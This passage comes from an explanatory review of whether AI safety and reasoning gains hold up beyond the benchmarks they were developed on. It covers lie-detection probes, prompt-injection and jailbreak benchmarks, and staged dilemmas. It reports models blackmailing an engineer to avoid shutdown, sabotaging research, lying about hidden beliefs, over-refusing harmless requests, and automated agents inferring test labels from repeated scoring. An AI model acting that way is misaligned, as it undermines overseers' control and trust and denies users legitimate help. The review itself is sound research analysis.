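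Lyu chose which public programs to use on these tests, so 82% is not an estimate of how much published gains are inflated. It also doesn't apply to every model or test. Almost none of the gain came from formatting in a larger pair with 32 billion parameters, trained with a different recipe. On MATH-500 and a set of school-level word problems, both base and trained models boxed nearly all their answers, so programs that looked only for boxes gave the trained models almost no false advantage. The problem is greatest when a lab trains on mathematics and then claims the improvement carries over to other subjects.

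The length of training also matters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model a strict score, which counted correct answers only in the required format, and a lenient score, which counted them in any format. A short training run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed the lenient score much less. The team then took the original model and strengthened the internal signals that training had amplified, most of them related to layout and mathematical symbols. This raised its strict score to 19.2% without reinforcement learning. But when training continued for another 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a real gain in correct answers. A lab that compares two methods after a short run may therefore mostly be measuring how quickly each one teaches the format.

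### Gains that need a correct reward

The best evidence that RLVR can teach something transferable comes from an experiment whose training problems were unrelated to the tests. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on automatically generated logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about invented properties, and the model must find which of four statements follows from them. They then tested the trained model on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and other subjects.

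The average score rose from 49.4% to 60.1%. Scores rose from 21.7% to 43.8% on AIME 2024 and from 20.0% to 31.3% on AIME 2025, so the gain carried over to the newer contest but was smaller there. Neither rewards that ignored correctness nor supervised training reproduced the improvement.

The design also controls for formatting, because the team trained other copies of the model on simpler puzzles that had the same prompt and answer format but only "if-then" rules. Those copies gained at most 2.6 points. Longer training does not fully explain the difference, since after about 100 steps the hardest puzzles had produced a gain of 6.3 points and the simplest 2.3. If the model had only been learning to format its answers, the simple puzzles should have helped about as much as the hard ones.

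The main experiment used one training run per setting and again started from a Qwen model. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorised test problems in the Qwen3 family too. But memorisation is unlikely to explain the result here, because if it did, rewards that ignored correctness should have brought out the same memorised answers.

In late 2026, RLVR is a routine part of building language models, and the low scores in the 2025 studies are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even before its logic training, Qwen3-4B scored 83.9% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the standardised retest. Gains are still hard to attribute. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the algorithm, the data and the way the model samples its answers.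 Most of the studies with careful controls also used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they can't show how much of the gain from a leading lab's much larger training runs would survive the same checks.

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes its existing successes more frequent. Du and colleagues examined 29 school-level problems that a Qwen model failed before training but solved afterward. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt, but all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues' analysis of DeepScaleR shows a similar pattern, with a gain on AIME 2024 of 9.0 points at one attempt but only 0.2 at ten. The logic training produced a larger gain over multiple attempts. With eight attempts per problem, Wang and colleagues' model went from solving 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems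 to solving 20. Eight attempts are too few to show that the additional problems were beyond the untrained model, because a model that solves a problem 2% of the time would fail all eight attempts 85% of the time.

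## Do safety techniques keep their gains outside the tests they were developed on?

Some safety techniques keep much of their gain on new tests, while others lose nearly all of it. Gains tend to last when researchers used several different tests at once or trained on data that looked little like the test.

A mistaken result does more harm in safety research than in research on games. When a lab wrongly concludes that an exploration bonus works, other researchers waste some time on it. But a lab that mistakenly believes a training method has stopped a model from being deceptive may trust the model with work it shouldn't be given.

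### A training method found by automated researchers

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct labels − weak model)

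Each term is an accuracy. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels instead, the PGR is 0.75.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April 2026). The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters teaching one of 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

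The agents scored 0.97 on the same test they used to develop their methods. The team withheld the test labels, but the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them used the scores to work out the labels of a few test examples. The team describes the test set as essentially a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the best one and used it to train the next generation. The agents also had far more time to search than the two humans. Their lead of 0.74 therefore reflects much more tuning and some luck as well as better ideas.

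Next, the team moved two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They could retune the hyperparameters but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. According to Wen and colleagues, it relied on guesses the strong model made before training, which were much weaker on code.

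Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the research post it had scored 0.78 on the tests it was developed on, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would do in production. The researchers suspect they failed to draw a strong enough signal from the production model, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

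A second test set doesn't always expose such tricks. When agents worked directly on the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. Methods that exploited patterns like this also scored well on test questions from a different source, presumably because those questions shared the pattern. The team therefore used mathematics and code only to check methods developed on chat.

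### Why the follow-up's methods carried over

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up, had better results outside the tests its methods were developed on. The researchers gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each problem, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the researchers took the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and measured the share of it that a method closed. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, so they had to make progress on every benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of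 60% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

The winning methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when the team applied methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held under Petri, a tool in which one language model stages difficult conversations with the model under test and another rates its behaviour.

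Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks mattered by having teams of agents each develop methods on only one. One team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the prompt-injection benchmark it was developed on. On two other benchmarks from the usual set, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%, respectively. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, which measures how often a model complies with disguised harmful requests. All three teams' best methods improved results on the benchmarks they were developed on, but their average change on the other benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero.

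This is good evidence that a single benchmark is too narrow. However, the prompt-injection method also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, a benchmark it had not been trained for. The main study held out InjecAgent to check its prompt-injection methods. This method would have passed that check despite failing on two other benchmarks for the same problem, so success on one held-out benchmark is weaker evidence than it seems.

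The jailbreak experiment also shows that a safety score can rise because a model refuses harmless requests along with harmful ones. On HarmBench, methods that the team rejected because their models refused too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted. One rejected model helped with only 6% of harmless requests. A lab that reported HarmBench alone would have preferred the rejected methods.

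For two problems, the team checked whether a higher score on the test a method was developed on led to a better Petri rating, which runs from 1 to 10, with lower being safer. They audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the agents' leaderboard.

| Place on the home leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
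| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middling methods got nearly all of the benefit that the winners did. On deception, the difference between the middle method and the winner is within the margin of error, so the home scores are little help in identifying the best of the better methods. Four methods per problem are too few to establish a general pattern, and the team suggests that small models may have little room to become safer. But the home ranking on such a leaderboard is probably a poor guide for choosing between two good methods.

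The August follow-up also used an easier outside test than the April study. Its methods had to beat an untrained model on the same kind of failure. In April, one method had to beat human-tuned rivals on a different task, and another had to work in production. The August results show that the techniques are useful beyond the benchmarks they were developed on, but not that they are better than other techniques.

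The August study's comparison with people doesn't settle that either. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, each chosen from about 150 attempts, while the 20% is the average of six single attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

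Claude Sonnet 5 also prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap, close to the released model's 72%. But this time the agents optimised the Petri rating itself, so the 65% doesn't measure how well the gain transfers to other tests.

### Training close to the test

Anthropic had the same problem in its own safety training. In 2025 it found that Claude and other models sometimes behaved very badly in staged dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it may try to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such misbehavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. It measured the average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

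| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The outside test in the first four rows was an automated audit, which covers a much wider range of bad behaviour than the development test. The team reports that training on dilemmas like those in the development test did not reduce misalignment in the audit. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained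 on them.

The advice data worked on both tests. In these conversations, a user asks about a hard choice and the assistant gives a careful answer, so the assistant itself is never tempted to do wrong. The model trained on them matched the best result on the staged dilemmas with about 1/28 of the data and had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the audit.

The experiment changed both the training data's similarity to the test and the quality of the answers, so it doesn't show that using data unlike the test is enough. Claude had reviewed each piece of advice and rewritten it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour on the staged dilemmas was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The team doesn't report results for the staged dilemmas with the same rewriting, which would have separated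 the effect of the answers' quality from that of their difference from the test.

Two other kinds of training helped in situations they did not resemble. One used documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. In a separate set of experiments, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The other added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises, even though the model never needed the tools. The model then improved faster on the staged dilemmas, in which it does use tools. Anthropic designed both the training and the audit, and the team warns that other labs may get different results.

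### How a test loses its value

If a lab trains on a safety test, the test may stop catching models that are still misaligned elsewhere, even if the training does no harm to the model. Kutasov and colleagues call training close to the evaluation risky for this reason.

Some invented numbers show how much a lab can lose. Suppose that 10% of a lab's candidate models have a broad tendency to misbehave. A test flags 90% of those models and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Among models that pass, the share with the problem is

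(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 1.2%

Now suppose the lab trains every candidate on scenarios like those in the test. The broad tendency is as common as before, but the test flags only 10% of the models that have it. The share among models that pass becomes

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.5%

Before the training, passing the test lowered a model's estimated risk from 10% to about 1%. After the training, many more models pass, but a pass barely changes the estimate. The lab may feel safer because the average score has improved, even though it has lost the warning the test used to provide.

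Overfitting makes a benchmark's scores less informative, which matters more for safety benchmarks than for Atari because few people use an Atari score to decide whether a system is safe to release. The damage is smaller if the lab has other tests of the same thing that it never trained on, but different safety benchmarks often measure different things. Training directly on a test can be reasonable if the problem really is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a model's weakness to one specific jailbreak.

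### Lie detectors and new kinds of lie

A lie detector for language models has to work on lies its developers never saw, because nobody has a collection of the lies a dangerous model would tell. The kind that needs the least computation is a linear probe, which computes a single score as the model writes a reply by taking a weighted sum of the activity inside the network. Developers choose the weights using examples of lies and honest answers.

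Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Using the probe in practice also requires a threshold above which a reply counts as a lie. Balanced accuracy measures performance at that threshold by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed.

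Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven datasets. The lies range from hiding insider trading to denying knowledge of a hazardous subject. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues trained probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on others, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the dataset a probe was trained on and 0.732 on other datasets. In 6 of 30 pairings, the probe did worse than guessing.

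Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar drop with a smaller model and ten datasets. Probes trained on part of the dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A standard general-purpose probe averaged 0.689. Its developers had trained it on simple facts that the model states after being told to be honest or deceptive. When Natarajan and colleagues varied the wording of those instructions, the best single wording raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

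They conclude that developers should build a separate probe for each type of deception. The 0.797 overstates what this would achieve, because the team selected each probe using the same data on which it reports the score. Experiments on artificial data suggest that matching the probe to the type of deception helps when the type is known in advance, but developers can't choose a matching probe for an unknown type.

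The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes. The choice of training facts explained 2.5%, and the choice of network layer 2.7%. Two labs that word their instructions differently could therefore report very different results for what they both call an instruction-trained probe.

### From lies on request to trained lies

Researchers train most of these probes on models instructed to lie. A model that lies because of something it learned in training would be more worrying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared the two cases at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The table gives median scores.

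| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on request | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, lies on request | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The first two detectors do no better than guessing in balanced accuracy, although the instruction-trained probe still has an AUROC of 0.75. It usually scores lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold the team set using ordinary conversations no longer separates them. A lab that reports only AUROC would miss this failure.

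The team invented the third detector and tuned the detectors on lies told on request, so its smaller drop needs independent confirmation. Another of their tests points to a likely reason for it. When they asked ordinary models to keep the gender secret, without training them to, the new probe still reached 0.85, but the other two detectors were already close to guessing. The older detectors seem to fail on this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it, while the new probe seems to fail mainly when it was.

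A fourth detector, a language model that reads the other model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score is inflated because the researchers kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

They had a good reason for that filter. A model that says something false is lying only if it believes otherwise, and training may have changed its belief or taught it to repeat a sentence. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. If such models aren't lying, the benchmark penalizes detectors for correctly finding no lie. This makes both earlier failures and earlier successes at transfer hard to interpret.

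The instruction-trained probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies on their own tests while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the released code that sets the threshold, and the corrected share of lies caught was 73.2%.

### A lead that reversed in a competition

Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid overfitting by using no labelled lies. They recorded a model's internal activity while it played honest and deceptive characters, and used the difference as a detector. They added a second signal for whether the model knows the answer to a question. They developed the detector on Liars' Bench, then applied it, without changing the procedure, to data from a public lie-detection competition. The table compares average AUROC.

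| Detector | Liars' Bench, five datasets | Competition, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals together | 0.906 | 0.657 |
| Character signal alone | 0.899 | 0.705 |
| Instruction-trained probe | 0.778 | 0.784 |

The new detector scores 0.128 higher than the older probe on the new detector's own test suite but 0.127 lower in the competition, where it would have placed 16th of 30. The two comparisons use different models, which may explain part of the reversal. When the team included the models' reasoning text, the new detector's score rose to 0.758 and the score for the character signal alone rose to 0.799.

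Part of the method's score on Liars' Bench, the benchmark it was developed on, came from the wording of the lies. In one dataset, the model lies by denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and 125 of the Llama model's 139 lies were worded as denials. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking inside the network, gives an AUROC of 0.916 there. When lies and honest answers used exactly the same words, the character signal did no better than the best of many random directions. Few papers test their own methods this strictly, and without these checks the Liars' Bench average would look like strong evidence of a general lie detector.

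### Preference training with a search for every method

Labs also train models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, partly to make them less harmful. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, does this without a separate reward model. For each pair of replies it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P₁/R₁) − log(P₂/R₂)])

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and rejected replies, and R₁ and R₂ are the probabilities under the model it started from. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training reacts. At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

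Many papers have since proposed variants of DPO. SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model, divides each reply's log-probability by its length and requires a minimum margin between the two replies. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own length-corrected version of DPO, and searched over settings for each. They trained one Microsoft model on one collection of safety and helpfulness data and tested it on another, with a reward model as the judge.

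| Best run of each method | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the judge | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Replies better than before preference training | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Average length of reply, in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |

SimPO's replies are clearly shorter, but its lead in quality is small. In a direct comparison of the best runs, its replies beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5%. Even this lead may be overstated, because SimPO had more chances of a high score. All three methods shared the same grid of learning rates and training lengths, but the team tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings and only five values of β for DPO, partly because SimPO has two settings to tune and DPO has one.

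The newer methods do have an advantage for someone who can't run a wide search. SimPO and LN-DPO performed better than DPO on average across all settings, and many DPO runs hardly improved on the starting model. When the team compared each method's 75th-percentile run instead of its best, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%. A variant can therefore be easier to tune without being better once tuned, and a comparison with DPO at default settings can't separate these two advantages. The searches took about 86,000 GPU-hours for one model and one pair of datasets, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

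### Simple methods in safe reinforcement learning

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent must earn reward while keeping its expected cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit d. A simple approach is to train on the reward minus a penalty, λ × cost, and to adjust λ during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (cost − d))

In a Lagrangian method, the penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks once the agent is within it. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a more specialised algorithm from 2017, calculates each update so that the new policy should nearly satisfy the limit, and it has a theoretical guarantee.

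*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite in which simulated robots move around obstacles. On these harder tasks, simple Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO kept to the cost limit more reliably than CPO. Achiam had led the work on CPO, so favouritism can't explain the result. CPO's safety guarantee assumes that the algorithm can accurately estimate the effect of an update, which is difficult with a large neural network.

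Results from a newer suite suggest that the Lagrangian method is still the safest choice but rarely the most capable. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds each. In the table, a method wins if it earns the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit.

| Method | Wins (of 24) | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 |
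|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 2 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a more responsive penalty (PID) | 1 | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| P3O | 8 | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| CRPO | 3 | 75% | 62% | 38% |

A lab that used only the easiest level would pick the PID version as the safest, although that version broke the limit on half of the tasks at level 2. Each level has eight tasks, so a difference of 12 or 13 percentage points amounts to one task, and only the larger drops are meaningful. CRAX doesn't include CPO, so it adds evidence for the Lagrangian method but doesn't repeat the 2019 comparison.

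Much of the ranking by reward depends on a setting that has nothing to do with safety. On a task where the robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping limit, ε, from 0.3 to 0.1. Rewards for three methods, including the plain Lagrangian one, rose from 25–34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS. Costs for the Lagrangian methods stayed near the limit under most settings. A paper that introduced FOCOPS on this task with ε at 0.3 could have attributed the method's lead to how it handles safety, when the lead came from an ordinary PPO setting.

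## Do safety benchmarks agree, and who checks a lab's own results?

Safety benchmarks can rank the same models in very different orders, and some mostly measure how capable a model is. This limits what a lab's safety claims can mean. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

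### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks that test how safely a language model behaves when it can act, for example by sending email or running code. They then compared twelve models on four of the benchmarks, running three themselves and using published scores for the fourth. AgentHarm asks the model to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide hostile instructions in material the model reads. ODCV-Bench puts the model under pressure to meet a performance target by breaking legal or ethical rules. The table shows seven of the models. Each figure is the share of cases in which the model behaved unsafely, so lower is better.

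| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

To measure agreement across all four, the team used Kendall's W, which does for several rankings what Kendall's tau does for two. Suppose m benchmarks each rank n models. Add up each model's ranks to get its total, R, and then calculate

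S = sum over models of (R − average R)²

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

If every benchmark gives the same order, the totals are as far apart as they can be and W is 1. If every model has the same total, W is 0. For example, if three benchmarks rank models A, B and C in the orders ABC, ACB and BAC, the totals are 4, 6 and 8, so S is 8 and W is 96/216, or 0.44. Tied ranks require a correction that makes the denominator smaller.

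For the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), so unrelated rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time. Unrelated rankings have an average W of 1/m, where m is the number of rankings, which is 0.25 here. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2 between pairs of rankings, so these benchmarks disagree slightly more than unrelated ones would.

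### Is the disagreement real?

The benchmarks cover different risks, and a model that handles one risk well may handle another badly. For example, it can refuse to help a fraudster and still obey an instruction hidden in an email. A low W may therefore reflect real differences between the models rather than a flaw in any benchmark.

Comparing AgentDojo with InjecAgent is a better test of whether safety benchmarks agree, because both measure prompt injection. Practically every attack on AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of the 50 on InjecAgent did. Li and colleagues suggest that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including hostile ones, but this doesn't explain why the same models didn't follow the hostile instructions on InjecAgent.

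Alternatively, the AgentDojo scores may be reversed. The team calculated them as one minus a figure called "security", so a mistake about what that figure counts would reverse the ranking. In that case, the leading commercial models would actually resist nearly all the attacks, and Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, would also be the least safe on AgentDojo. The team checked that four of AgentDojo's five simulated workspaces rank the models similarly, but this would be true even if the scale were reversed.

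Recalculating W from the paper's rounded scores, with the correction for ties, gives about 0.19 (p ≈ 0.67) instead of 0.10, which still shows no agreement. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), although much of that comes from Grok being the worst on every benchmark. The column is only suspected to be backwards, and someone would have to inspect the raw outputs to find out. Until then, the study is weak evidence that safety benchmarks disagree.

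Small samples also make the rankings less reliable. Ten of the eleven models tie at zero on InjecAgent, so W effectively compares only three rankings. On AgentHarm, which also used 50 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 (0.01 to 0.13) overlaps that for Kimi K2.5 (0.11 to 0.33), even though the two models rank first and tenth of the eleven. Such noise makes rankings disagree even if the benchmarks measure the same thing.

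Ranking models is also different from ranking techniques. A new technique that halved every number in the table would be a large improvement on all four benchmarks but would leave W unchanged. The prompt-injection method that did well on its home benchmark and failed on two others is more direct evidence that the benchmark matters when comparing techniques.

### When a better model looks like a safer technique

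Some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this with 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks of general ability, which cover things like mathematics and common sense:

1. They rescaled the scores on each ability benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They found the weighted sum of the twelve scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This sum is a model's capability score, and it captured 70.8% of the variation.
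3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by safety score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models without ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

It is 100% when the two orders are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a positive figure means more capable models look safer.

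| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising strong models | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
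| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and the benchmarks in the first four rows correlate with general ability at least that strongly. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied have this problem. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

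The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues scored it in two ways on the same questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, and root-mean-square calibration error had one of 20.1%. The reason is that

Brier score = calibration error + average of P(1 − P)

where the calibration error is squared and P is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence. Consider one model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. A lab could replace the second model with the first and report a large improvement in calibration.

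A safety technique can also get credit for gains that came from capability. Suppose models gain 4 points on a safety benchmark for each extra unit of capability. A lab adds a new safety technique to a model that is 3 units more capable than its predecessor, and the score rises by 14 points. Capability alone would have raised it by 12, which leaves 2 for the technique. Testing the same model with and without the technique would avoid this mistake. Ren and colleagues agree, but they argue that researchers tend to abandon such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular, so they prefer benchmarks on which capability doesn't help.

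A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capabilities. If more capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, they are safer in that respect, and the mistake is to credit the technique for the improvement. As the paper says, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The paper's senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had worked on benchmarks at both ends of the table, including ETHICS and WMDP, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the results. However, the models tested are old, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the correlations could be different for current models.

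Newer work on agents points to the opposite danger, that an agent can look safe because it is too incompetent to complete the attacker's task. More capable models misbehaved more or were more vulnerable on several of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed. Twenty-four of the 40 measure only unsafe behaviour, so a safe agent can get the same score as one that fails at everything or refuses everything. Li and colleagues recommend comparing agents that are equally useful on harmless tasks.

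### How much a clean result proves

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% test only for known types of failure and that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those justify the distinction.

They also point out that a pass rate doesn't account for how often a problem comes up in real use, and suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how common that type is. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rates differ by a factor of about seven. In a large collection of real conversations, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.93% were for sexual content. Multiplying gives about one self-harm failure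 per 91,000 total requests and one sexual content failure per 111, a factor of about 800. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) A technique that worked only on self-harm could raise the benchmark score while barely changing the total number of failures in real use. It could still be the better technique if self-harm failures do much more harm, but neither the pass rate nor the frequency measures severity.

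The number of prompts limits what a test can prove. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a clean result, in which a model produces no harmful output on n prompts. The question is whether its true rate of harm is p or only half of p, since a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

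The first row of the table shows Kaur's figures for the number of prompts needed, and the other rows apply the same formulas to rarer harms.

| Higher rate of harm, p | Halve the odds that the rate is p | Less than a 5% chance of a clean result if the rate is p | Cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.001% | about 139,000 | about 300,000 | about 461,000 |

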